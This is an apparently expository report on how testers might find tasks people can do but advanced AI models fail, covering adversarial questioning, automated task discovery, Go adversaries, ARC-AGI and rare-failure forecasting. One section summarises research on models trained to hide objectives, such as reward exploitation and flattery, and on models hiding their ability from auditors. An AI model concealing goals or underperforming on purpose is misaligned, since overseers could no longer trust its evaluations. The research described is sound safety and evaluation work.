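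Those models are now old, and Kamath and colleagues found that captions written to include the missing information improved results. But testers can still use the method to choose tasks. They could look for other things that people notice but rarely write down, such as which way a door opens. They could do some of this without access to the data, because the researchers predicted the four gaps from theories of communication before counting anything.

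If a model passes a task that seemed too hard for it, testers with access to the training data can also check whether the answer was in the training set. A developer that won't hand over the whole set could run searches on the testers' behalf.

### Do testers with more access find more?

Casper and colleagues argue that testers should have access to a model's internals, partly because studying how a model works can provide some evidence that a whole type of failure is absent. Such evidence would be especially valuable after a search that finds no failures. But their paper is mainly about harmful behaviour, and no published experiment appears to measure how much this access helps people find missing abilities.

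The closest evidence comes from audits in which researchers plant a flaw and other people look for it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to hide this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Researchers could also plant gaps to check how well Legg's testers search.

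That experiment concerned a hidden objective, which influences what a model tries to do, whereas Legg's testers are looking for something a model can't do. It also involved only four teams, so the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model.

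The most useful addition was a black-box tool in which another model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that used activations helped with some models but did worse than chat alone on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3%, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

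Useful evidence from inside a model didn't always help the auditing agent. In one case, the activations pointed to the format of programming-competition problems, which was a strong clue because the hidden behaviour was to write programs that only appeared to solve impossible problems. The agent didn't make the connection and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a skilled person with two months might make better use of the same tools.

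The study by Taylor and colleagues is closer to Legg's test, because its auditors were people and the flaws concerned ability. A team of three or four people had to work out which of five models were hiding some of their ability. In the first 160 hours, or about four tester-weeks, they had the weights and could read activations but couldn't retrain the models. They classified only one of the five correctly. Their probes had flagged Cedar, one of the two models hiding ability, but they didn't trust the probes and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

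With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, the testers caught Cedar and got two of the five right. They ran out of time before fine-tuning Oak on the hacking challenges, which would probably have exposed it. They were also 95% confident that a third model, Yew, was hiding something, but Yew was a small, weak model that the other side had made look larger by adding layers that did nothing.

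Access to internals is therefore worth having, but it doesn't replace trying a wide variety of tasks. Each team of ten testers would need one or two extra engineers to build the tools and filter their results. The engineers should practise on an older model first, so they don't spend the first weeks of the search learning which signals to trust. Everyone else should keep inventing tasks, since the best tool in *AuditBench* also worked by producing more varied inputs.

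### What developers will allow

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals and training data as "currently highly limited". For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to outputs and raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness, and answers to some questions. It does not list access to activations or weights.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting this access. A leaked copy of the weights would give away the whole model, and fine-tuning can remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that even token probabilities can help an outsider work out details of a model's design.

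Testers often have too little time as well. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. One month, the low end of Legg's "a month or two", only just meets that standard.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to give testers access without handing over the weights. Testers could run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers, perhaps after trying them on a mock version of the model. They could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. But both options could let the developer see the testers' tasks, which is another reason to run the model on a third party's computers.

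The testers also need the right to publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. In Legg's test, the developer can reasonably ask the testers to keep details of the model's design secret, but it shouldn't be able to stop them from publishing the verdict or describing a confirmed failure.

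### Turning a weakness inside the model into a task

Interpretability tools still explain only part of what happens inside a model. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into "features" that researchers can label. When Taylor and colleagues applied one to an ordinary Llama model during ability tests, the most active feature had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't explicitly refused anything. A tester who relied on the label could have wasted days investigating refusals.

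A finding about the model's internals counts only if it leads to a task that people can do and the model can't. Suppose a probe can tell apart diagrams with up to seven lines meeting at a point, but confuses eight with nine. The tester suspects that the model can't count beyond seven and asks a colleague to draw 20 new diagrams with eight or nine lines. If people count the lines correctly and the model doesn't, the tester can send this candidate failure to the judges for confirmation. If the model also counts them correctly, there is no failure to report, because the model must have a way of counting that the probe missed.

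## Searching for tasks that people can do and the model cannot

A tester with two months and a frozen model needs a routine, because most ideas will come to nothing and the good ones take many hours of work. Suppose a tester starts from one of Legg's weak spots, counting the lines that leave one point in a network diagram. The search could go like this:

1. Write down a suspicion that a test could refute, such as "the model miscounts when more than six lines meet at a point".
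2. Write the plainest task that would show it, with one clear drawing, one question and an answer nobody could dispute.
3. Run the task several times. If the model is right every time, make it slightly harder or drop the idea.
4. Change one thing at a time, such as the thickness of the lines or the wording, to see which changes make the model succeed.
5. Find the boundary by adjusting whichever feature matters until successes turn into failures.
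6. Give the task to about five people who have never seen it, and drop it if more than one of them gets it wrong.
7. Send the judges a description of the whole class of tasks, with examples from both sides of the boundary, so that a colleague can write fresh versions and a full group of people can try them.

The order mostly reflects cost. An attempt by the model usually costs cents, while testing five people costs about $65 at the rate ARC Prize paid. If the tester isn't sure people can do the task, step 6 should come before the hours of work in steps 4 and 5.

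A boundary also helps to explain a failure. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a model labelled G12 correctly answered 99% of questions about graphs shown as pictures when the graphs were the smallest of four sizes, then 85%, 47% and 41% as they grew. Another model, G4, was right only 43% of the time at the largest size even when it received the graph as text. But when the researchers asked it about each connection separately, it got every one right in all 400 graphs. It had trouble combining the facts, so a tester should next try other tasks that combine many simple facts, such as making a seating plan.

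Experts can guess which tasks a model might fail from older models' mistakes, from a model's internals, or from how people do a task. Legg took the last approach in his interview with Google DeepMind, where he described a person looking at one part of a diagram after another and counting mentally. A model that can't shift its attention in a similar way may also struggle to count the people in a queue or follow one cable through a tangle.

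### Legg's weak spots a year later

Legg's 2025 list is an obvious place to start, but testers should check each item again before spending weeks on it.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether current models can learn a job over months. The evidence is mostly expert opinion. Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, notes that Hassabis also counted continual learning among the missing abilities. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is an interview with two researchers who founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They have a commercial reason to call the problem unsolved, although Sutton calls one part of it, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, "totally curable". Legg thought that continual learning would need new algorithms, whereas more data of the right kind could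 fix some of the visual weaknesses. If he is right, the gap in learning will probably last longer than those visual weaknesses, but it is also the hardest to confirm in two months.

Several research groups have built versions of Legg's two-car question, which tests judgement of relative size in perspective. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) renders pairs of objects and moves the camera towards one of them, so that the smaller object can look larger. *SpatiaLab* (2026) includes questions about a distant car that looks smaller than a nearby bicycle.

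The results so far are mixed. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that many vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, judge distance partly by how high an object is in the picture. Apparent size could mislead them in the same way, but the Qwen model relied little on size and still did little better than guessing. In *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026), 12 models estimated the real size of objects in pictures that the researchers had enlarged by a factor of 1.4 or shrunk to 0.6 of their original size. A model that read size off the picture would have given estimates that differed by a factor of about 2.3 (1.4 ÷ 0.6). None did, although shrinking the pictures made nearly half of the models less accurate.

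These studies are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a tester has to repeat the tests on it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for this, with some scenes where size and height in the picture agree with the true depth and others where they conflict with it. If a model fails on both kinds, perspective isn't the cause.

*Counting the lines at a point.* This weakness has the best recent evidence. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-VL 8B correctly counted the arrows pointing at a given node 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. It scored 83.8% on the total number of lines but only 53.9% on which way an arrow pointed, where guessing would give 50%. It may therefore have been misreading the arrowheads, so a tester should repeat the question with plain lines, as in Legg's example.

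Larger models do better but still make mistakes. In *Knossos and Ariadne*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every node (labelled point) and connection in a diagram. Their score, F1, combines the share of reported items that are real with the share of real items that the model reports. GPT-5.6 scored 96.8% on nodes but 81.1% on connections. The diagrams average about 23 connections, so the connection score is roughly equivalent to missing four and inventing four. GPT-5.6 scored 68.7% on the network-style diagrams in a separate real-world set.

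### People writing questions until the model errs

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied adversarial question writing to natural language inference, the task of deciding from a short passage whether a statement is definitely true, definitely false or neither.

A paid worker received a passage and a target answer, then wrote a statement to match. The worker saw the probability the model gave each answer, and so could tell whether a rewrite was closer to fooling the model. Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. One passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

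Two other people checked each apparent error, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had workers look for its errors.

| Round | Model attacked | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Mean tries | Mean time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | RoBERTa models, with round 1 in training | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5.9 minutes |
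| 3 | RoBERTa models, with rounds 1 and 2 in training | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4.7 minutes |

The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because the passages now included news, fiction and speech. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

In rounds 2 and 3, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, even though the writers were trying to write clear statements. Legg's testers should expect checkers to reject many of the failures they find, too. His test also needs a much stricter check than this one. If only 60% of people would give the intended answer to a question, a majority of three checkers would still approve it about 65% of the time.

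The failures carried over only partly to other models. BERT got every question in the round 1 test set wrong, because the researchers had selected questions it failed. A RoBERTa model that had never trained on such questions got 47.6% of them right. Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's score on the first test set to 73.8%, but it scored only 48.9% and 44.4% on the later two, where guessing would give 33%.

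A bigger change of model can make a whole collection of tasks obsolete. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a benchmark that most models did poorly on when it was published but that was "solved" soon after BERT appeared. An older model's failures are therefore a good source of tasks to try, but each one needs to be tested again on the new model.

Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, extended the method to other tasks, including answering questions and detecting hate speech. The hate-speech collection went through four rounds, according to *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023). But most Dynabench tasks reported no human performance, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). One exception was a set of adversarial questions about images, which other people answered far better than the models did. Legg's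 testers should likewise have other people attempt the tasks they find.

### One model testing another

A language model can also propose the tasks. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the model that proposes tasks the scientist and the model under test the subject. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a short program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It discards ideas too similar to existing ones. The subject then attempts each task several times, and the software records a failure only if the subject fails consistently.

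With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. Some of the tasks it failed look trivial. When asked to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but left "dog" unchanged.

People asked to judge the tasks considered 92.2% of them clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automated scoring. When they disagreed with it, the automated judge had more often accepted a wrong answer than rejected a right one, so a search like this will miss some failures. Agreement was good on easy tasks, the kind Legg's testers want.

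However, people only rated how hard the tasks looked. Testing 50 people to measure how many can do a task costs about $640, roughly 6,400 times as much as creating the task, so testers would have to choose a few tasks from a long list.

The choice of scientist also affects which tasks are found. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them more unusual. About a fifth of GPT-4o's own ideas were still new after 5,000 proposals. A team should use several models as scientists and not expect any of them to run out of ideas soon.

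Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, added a way to decide where to search next. Their software either jumps to a new topic or makes small changes to a question it has already tried. It gives each option a score of

p + β √(ln N / n)

where p is the share of attempts from that option that produced a failure, n is the number of attempts from it, N is the number from the whole group of options, and β sets how much to favour neglected options. Suppose β is 1 and a tester has tried two ideas. The first produced four failures in eight attempts and scores 0.5 + √(ln 10 / 8), or 1.04. The second produced none in two attempts and scores √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, so it gets the next attempt. If that also finds nothing, its score drops to 0.89 and the search returns to the first idea. A human team could use the same rule to decide when to give up on an idea.

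The software groups similar failures and compares those at the edge of each group with the closest questions the model got right. This automates much of the search for the boundary between what the model gets right and what it gets wrong. On questions derived from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 86% wrong, compared with 67% and 46% on questions from two earlier search methods. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model, got 36% wrong.

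Those rates measure how well the software finds errors, whether or not people could answer the questions. When Huang and colleagues followed successive GPT and Mistral models, some of the remaining failures were in specialities such as hyperfine splitting, an atomic physics topic that very few people know. For Legg's test, the scientist needs instructions to propose only tasks that, for example, a twelve-year-old could do. Testers should also check the answers, because Huang and colleagues warn that ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can look like model failures.

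### Training an opponent

A striking search of this kind took place in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but couldn't see the weights.

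The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

The researchers repeated the search against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

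Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. With 100 of these chips, training would take about 22 days, which fits within Legg's month or two. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

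One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to repeat the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. The attack also worked against other Go programs, so the weakness wasn't specific to one set of weights.

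KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions and two other defences.

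| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | New trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
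| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New program with a different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But each defence worked best against attacks the program had already faced, whereas people who could easily handle one kind of ring could also handle the others.

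Losing a game of Go isn't enough for a model to fail Legg's test, because most people don't play Go. But a tester could teach people and the model the rule for capturing stones, show them several boards, and ask which group is about to be captured. If people usually answer correctly and the model doesn't, the attack that beat the model at Go has led to a candidate failure.

Training an adversary against a general model would be harder than training one against a Go program, where a win is a clear reward. The adversary should earn a reward only when the model fails and people succeed, but nobody can run a human study after each of a million attempts. Without those studies, the adversary would probably learn to write impossible or broken questions. The best compromise is to choose a family of tasks that people have already shown they can do, such as a simple board game, and let the adversary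 choose only the moves.

### From a miscount to a class of failures

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) applied most of the steps above to the suspicion that models miscount things in diagrams. It examined whether they fail at seeing or at counting. The main model was Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low reasoning setting.

Many of the original questions would be no use in Legg's test. One was to count the ways to join all the points of a small grid without making a loop. For a drawing with 20 points, the answer was 324,268, which hardly anyone could work out by hand. But while checking how the model read the drawings, Liu found a simpler weakness.

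Liu first tested the model without the picture, using large grids, from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points, with some of the lines missing. When the model received an exact list of the lines as text and wrote a program to count from it, it answered 57 of 60 questions correctly. When it had to write the program from the picture, it answered only six correctly. With another prompt, it wrote 28 wrong programs from the pictures. All 28 contained a wrong list of lines, but 22 gave the correct count for the lines they listed. The model could do the counting but was misreading the picture.

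Liu then found that the model missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines (2.7%) but only six of 1,393 vertical ones (0.4%). When Liu turned the pictures by 90 degrees, the misses moved to the lines that were now horizontal, so they depended on a line's direction on the page and not on the particular line.

The model was also less accurate on large grids. It copied 88% of the smaller grids exactly, but only 13 of the 24 large ones. Cutting the large pictures into pieces made the results worse.

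Liu then made 96 new grids and registered the predictions in advance. The model copied 57 grids exactly when it read the same upright picture twice and used close-ups to settle disagreements. It copied 86 exactly when one of the two readings was of a rotated picture. A half-turn helped as much as a quarter-turn, even though it leaves horizontal lines horizontal, so the improvement came from a second, different look rather than from turning difficult lines into easy ones. The model also missed horizontal lines 4.7 times as often as vertical ones in diagrams drawn as circuit boards, floor plans and transit maps.

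A tester could now describe the class as "overlooking horizontal lines in large, grid-like diagrams". Confirming it as a failure case also requires a task that people can do. Copying a whole 10 by 10 grid is too hard, because the grid has up to 180 lines, and a person with a 99% chance of getting each line right would copy all 180 correctly only about 16% of the time. If the task only asked about a single line, a model that misses about 3% of lines would score too close to people.

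A better task might be to show a complete grid with three horizontal lines removed and ask where the gaps are. Most people would probably spot them quickly. If the model overlooked each of the other 87 horizontal lines 2.7% of the time, independently, it would report at least one false gap in about 91% of grids. Its errors may not be independent, so the tester has to try the task on the model and then measure how well people do it.

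The model may still find the gaps easily if the developer's named harness lets it rotate and enlarge pictures, and the task would then not be a failure case. The tester should also use the agreed reasoning setting, which may be higher than the one in Liu's main experiments.

### How searches go wrong

Testers can easily concentrate on famous failures, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry" or deciding whether 0.9 is bigger than 0.11. Developers also know these examples, and a model may have learned the answer without learning the skill. To address this, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses original and altered versions of classic visual illusions, each with controls. Testers can alter other famous examples in the same way, as with the redrawn Müller-Lyer lines.

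Testers on the same team also crowd into the same areas, because one early success makes everyone want to try something similar. The organisers can read the testers' private logs, sort the attempts by type each week, and direct people towards neglected areas without revealing what anyone has found. They could also assign each tester a different one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties every week. This would leave less time to follow up a promising idea, so a tester who finds a candidate failure should be allowed to keep working on it.

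Another mistake is to treat one bad answer as proof of a gap in ability. A model that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has only a one in 8,000 chance of failing three repeats in a row, so repeating the task a few times at the start can save days of work on a random error.

The mistake that wastes the most time is spending weeks on a task that people also fail. Even benchmarks designed to find gaps between people and AI can be harder for people than they look. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize defines AGI much as Legg does, as the point when nobody can find problems that humans can do and AI cannot. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, he describes testing 400 people on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to be relatively easy for humans. The average person scored 66%. Many of the puzzles would therefore miss an 80% threshold for what people can "typically" do, no matter how badly a model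 did on them.

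## Why failures become harder to find as models improve

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, has spent more than two years on work similar to that of Legg's testers. It looks for tasks that people can do and AI systems can't, to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Its benchmark is now in its third version, and each version has lasted less time than the one before.

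### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of the ARC benchmark in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Progress was slow for years. In June 2024, when the ARC Prize competition opened, the record was 39%, according to the headlines on ARC Prize's blog. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

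Version 2 followed on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, and a solver often had to combine several. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so the best commercial models probably reached similar scores sooner.

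For version 3, the foundation replaced the grids with games that have no instructions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a move from "passive fluid intelligence" to adapting on the fly. The foundation tested the idea in July 2025 with a few preview games and a competition for AI agents. The winner scored 12.58%, mostly by learning which actions changed the screen. It completed 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The designers realised that random search could beat some of the games, so they set out to make later games more resistant to it.

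The full version came out on 25 March 2026, when the best models scored under 1%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 1% at the start of May. In July, OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing math problem. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the more generous harness.

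| Version | Task | Released | Earlier score | Later score | Roughly how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 2019 | 39% (June 2024) | 87.5% (December 2024) | 5 years |
| 2 | The same, with more complicated rules | March 2025 | 24.03% (2025 competition) | 91.25% (December 2026) | 20 months, for competition entries |
| 3 | Learn a game without instructions | March 2026 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) | 5 months |

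The table compares different kinds of system, and growing interest and prize money explain part of the acceleration. Even so, building version 3 took longer than beating it. The launch came eight months after the preview, and Astra achieved a near-perfect score a little over five months after the launch.

The foundation had also expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on games they could finish, and on the preview games they did. But with the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks the pattern is closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A tester who compares how quickly a model and people learn a simple game may therefore find no gap.

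A system can also do well without a large laboratory's computers. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model to run on a single workstation graphics card. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours, without training on the test games. As it played, it kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out.

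ARC-AGI differs from Legg's test in two ways. The foundation publishes the format and some sample games, so developers know what to prepare for. A weakness that no developer has heard of should last longer. The foundation also had to build 135 games that no model could beat, whereas Legg's testers need only one task that one model fails.

ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. For its next benchmarks, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). Most people can do neither, so such a benchmark wouldn't help Legg's testers much.

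### Puzzles that used to fool models

Short trick questions have had a similar history. In 2024, well-known chatbots miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" and said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. As recently as February 2026, most models Opper tested got the car-wash question wrong on a single run.

A current model's answers to these exact questions are weak evidence because developers know the questions. Humanity's First Exam provides better evidence, since its questions are just as easy for people and most are private. The exam consists of questions that earlier models had failed, yet the best current models get nearly all of them right on a single attempt.

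Heavy users of the newest models describe the same change. Mollick (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in places, but that this is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes the gaps harder to describe. That also makes them harder to turn into tests.

### Fewer tasks fail

The simplest reason failures become harder to find is that a better model fails fewer tasks. If a tester picks tasks at random from all the things people can do, and the model fails a share q of them, the tester will need to try 1/q tasks on average to find the first failure. That average rises from 20 tasks to 2,000 when the failure rate falls from one in 20 to one in 2,000.

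The length of a search also depends on luck. If a system fails one task in 2,000, half of all searches would find a failure within 1,386 tasks, but one in 20 would still have found none after 5,990.

In the red-teaming sessions with 20 people, a tester made one attempt every 11 minutes. At that pace, trying 20 tasks takes less than four hours, and trying 2,000 takes 367 hours, or about 18 tester-weeks if each tester searches for 20 hours a week. A search of 160 tester-weeks is long enough for that. But if the share of tasks the model fails drops to one in 200,000, finding a single failure would take more than 1,800 tester-weeks, over 11 times the whole search.

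Good testers pick tasks by hunch rather than at random. If their hunches find failures ten times as often as chance, they need to try 200 tasks instead of 2,000. But these hunches come largely from the mistakes of earlier models, and developers study those mistakes too.

### Developers fix the failures they know about

Once a failure becomes public, developers can train the next model on similar tasks. The remaining failures are mostly ones nobody has thought of, so they are much harder to find than you would expect from their number.

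Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses. Eighty are easy to think of, and a tester has a 10% chance of finding each of them in any given week. The other 20 are obscure, and the chance is 0.1% for each. One tester would then find about eight weaknesses a week (80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.001 = 8.02). If the developer fixes all 80 of the easy ones, the model still has a fifth of its weaknesses, but the tester would find only 0.02 a week, or one every 50 weeks, which is a rate about 400 times lower.

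These numbers are invented, but the trend is realistic. Crowdworkers, for example, found errors much less often in the question-answering model that had also trained on machine-written adversarial questions. KataGo's weakness apparently went unexploited for years, so going a long time without finding a failure doesn't mean that few remain.

Fixes don't always last, either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted, a problem Mowshowitz had thought models were past. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company had more work to do to make the new models nice to work with. Testers should therefore retry tasks that earlier models failed, which takes only a day or two. They should look especially at misunderstood requests, because people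 typically understand what a colleague means by an ordinary request.

### Failures that come and go

As models improve, they may go from failing a task every time to failing it only occasionally. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs five attempts if the model fails half the time, 59 if it fails 5% of the time and 299 if it fails 1% of the time. A tester who tries each idea only three times will miss most failures that occur 5% of the time or less.

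A tester who finds a failure still has to show that the model makes more mistakes than people do, which becomes expensive as their error rates get closer. If people succeed at a task 92% of the time and the model 60%, the tester needs about 24 people and 24 attempts by the model to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If people succeed 99% of the time and the model 93%, the tester needs about 160 of each. At roughly $13 per person, the human participants cost about $300 in the first case and $2,100 in the second.

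Even then, a gap of six points falls short of the 20-point minimum unless the tester combines many such questions into one longer task.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

If failures are rare, testers would like to know whether another 50,000 attempts are likely to produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, developed a way to estimate whether a model that behaves well in a small test will misbehave once it has handled far more requests. Their main experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In Legg's test, the behaviour to predict would be a wrong answer.

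The method relies on each query having some probability of producing the bad behaviour, even if the model handles it correctly today. The researchers call this the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by running the query many times, or sometimes directly from the model's token probabilities. The tester can then use the highest few elicitation probabilities in a sample to estimate the highest one likely in a much larger sample.

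Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln p(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten worst queries. In other words, each time n grows tenfold, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 variations of a counting task. The model gets the worst one in 100 wrong at least 1% of the time, and the worst one in 1,000 wrong 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate, −ln p falls from 4.61 to 3.00, so it is multiplied by 0.65. If every further tenfold increase in variations multiplies it by 0.65 again, −ln p falls to 1.95 for the worst one in 10,000, which is a failure rate of 14%, and to 1.27 for the worst one in 100,000. The model would then get the worst of 100,000 variations wrong about 28% of the time, even though it got none of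 the original 1,000 wrong more than about 5% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. That is a relatively small error, because these probabilities can differ by factors of thousands. Across all sample sizes, their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

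Estimating the probabilities by repeated runs takes many queries. In one experiment the researchers ran each query 100 times, or 500 times for substances where too few queries had produced anything. They then predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. Running 1,000 variations of a task 100 times each would use 100,000 queries, an eighth of the allowance in the 20-tester example.

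The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as earlier ones. That's reasonable for a program producing variations of one task, but not for a person who thinks of something new. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study attackers who adapt. A team can use the method to decide when to stop generating network diagrams, but not to predict whether someone will have a better idea.

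If the model does exceptionally badly on only one variation in 100,000, that suggests a quirk and wouldn't meet the requirement for failures on fresh versions. Testers would do better to forecast the share of variations that the model fails more than half the time, which the researchers call the behaviour frequency. A large share suggests a real class of failures.

The forecasts can also help a team decide which AI model should write its questions. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. Their forecasts correctly identified the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the probabilities the two options reached differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

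### Longer tasks slow everything down

When a model almost never fails at short tasks, testers can give it longer ones. A model that makes an uncorrected mistake on 1% of steps has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If a newer model makes such mistakes on 0.1% of steps, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

At a minute per step, the human version of the task grows from a little over an hour to eleven and a half hours. Testing 50 people at ARC Prize's session rate of $115 for 90 minutes would cost about $4,400 for the short task and $44,000 for the long one. A tester can revise a five-minute puzzle several times in an afternoon, but needs most of a week to revise an eleven-hour task and try it on five new people.

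People still have to succeed at the longer task. For 80% of them to get through 693 steps, they can average no more than about one uncorrected mistake per 3,100 steps. Hardly anyone copies figures that accurately without checking. Lengthening a task therefore works best when people can notice and correct their mistakes, as they do when cooking a meal or packing for a trip.

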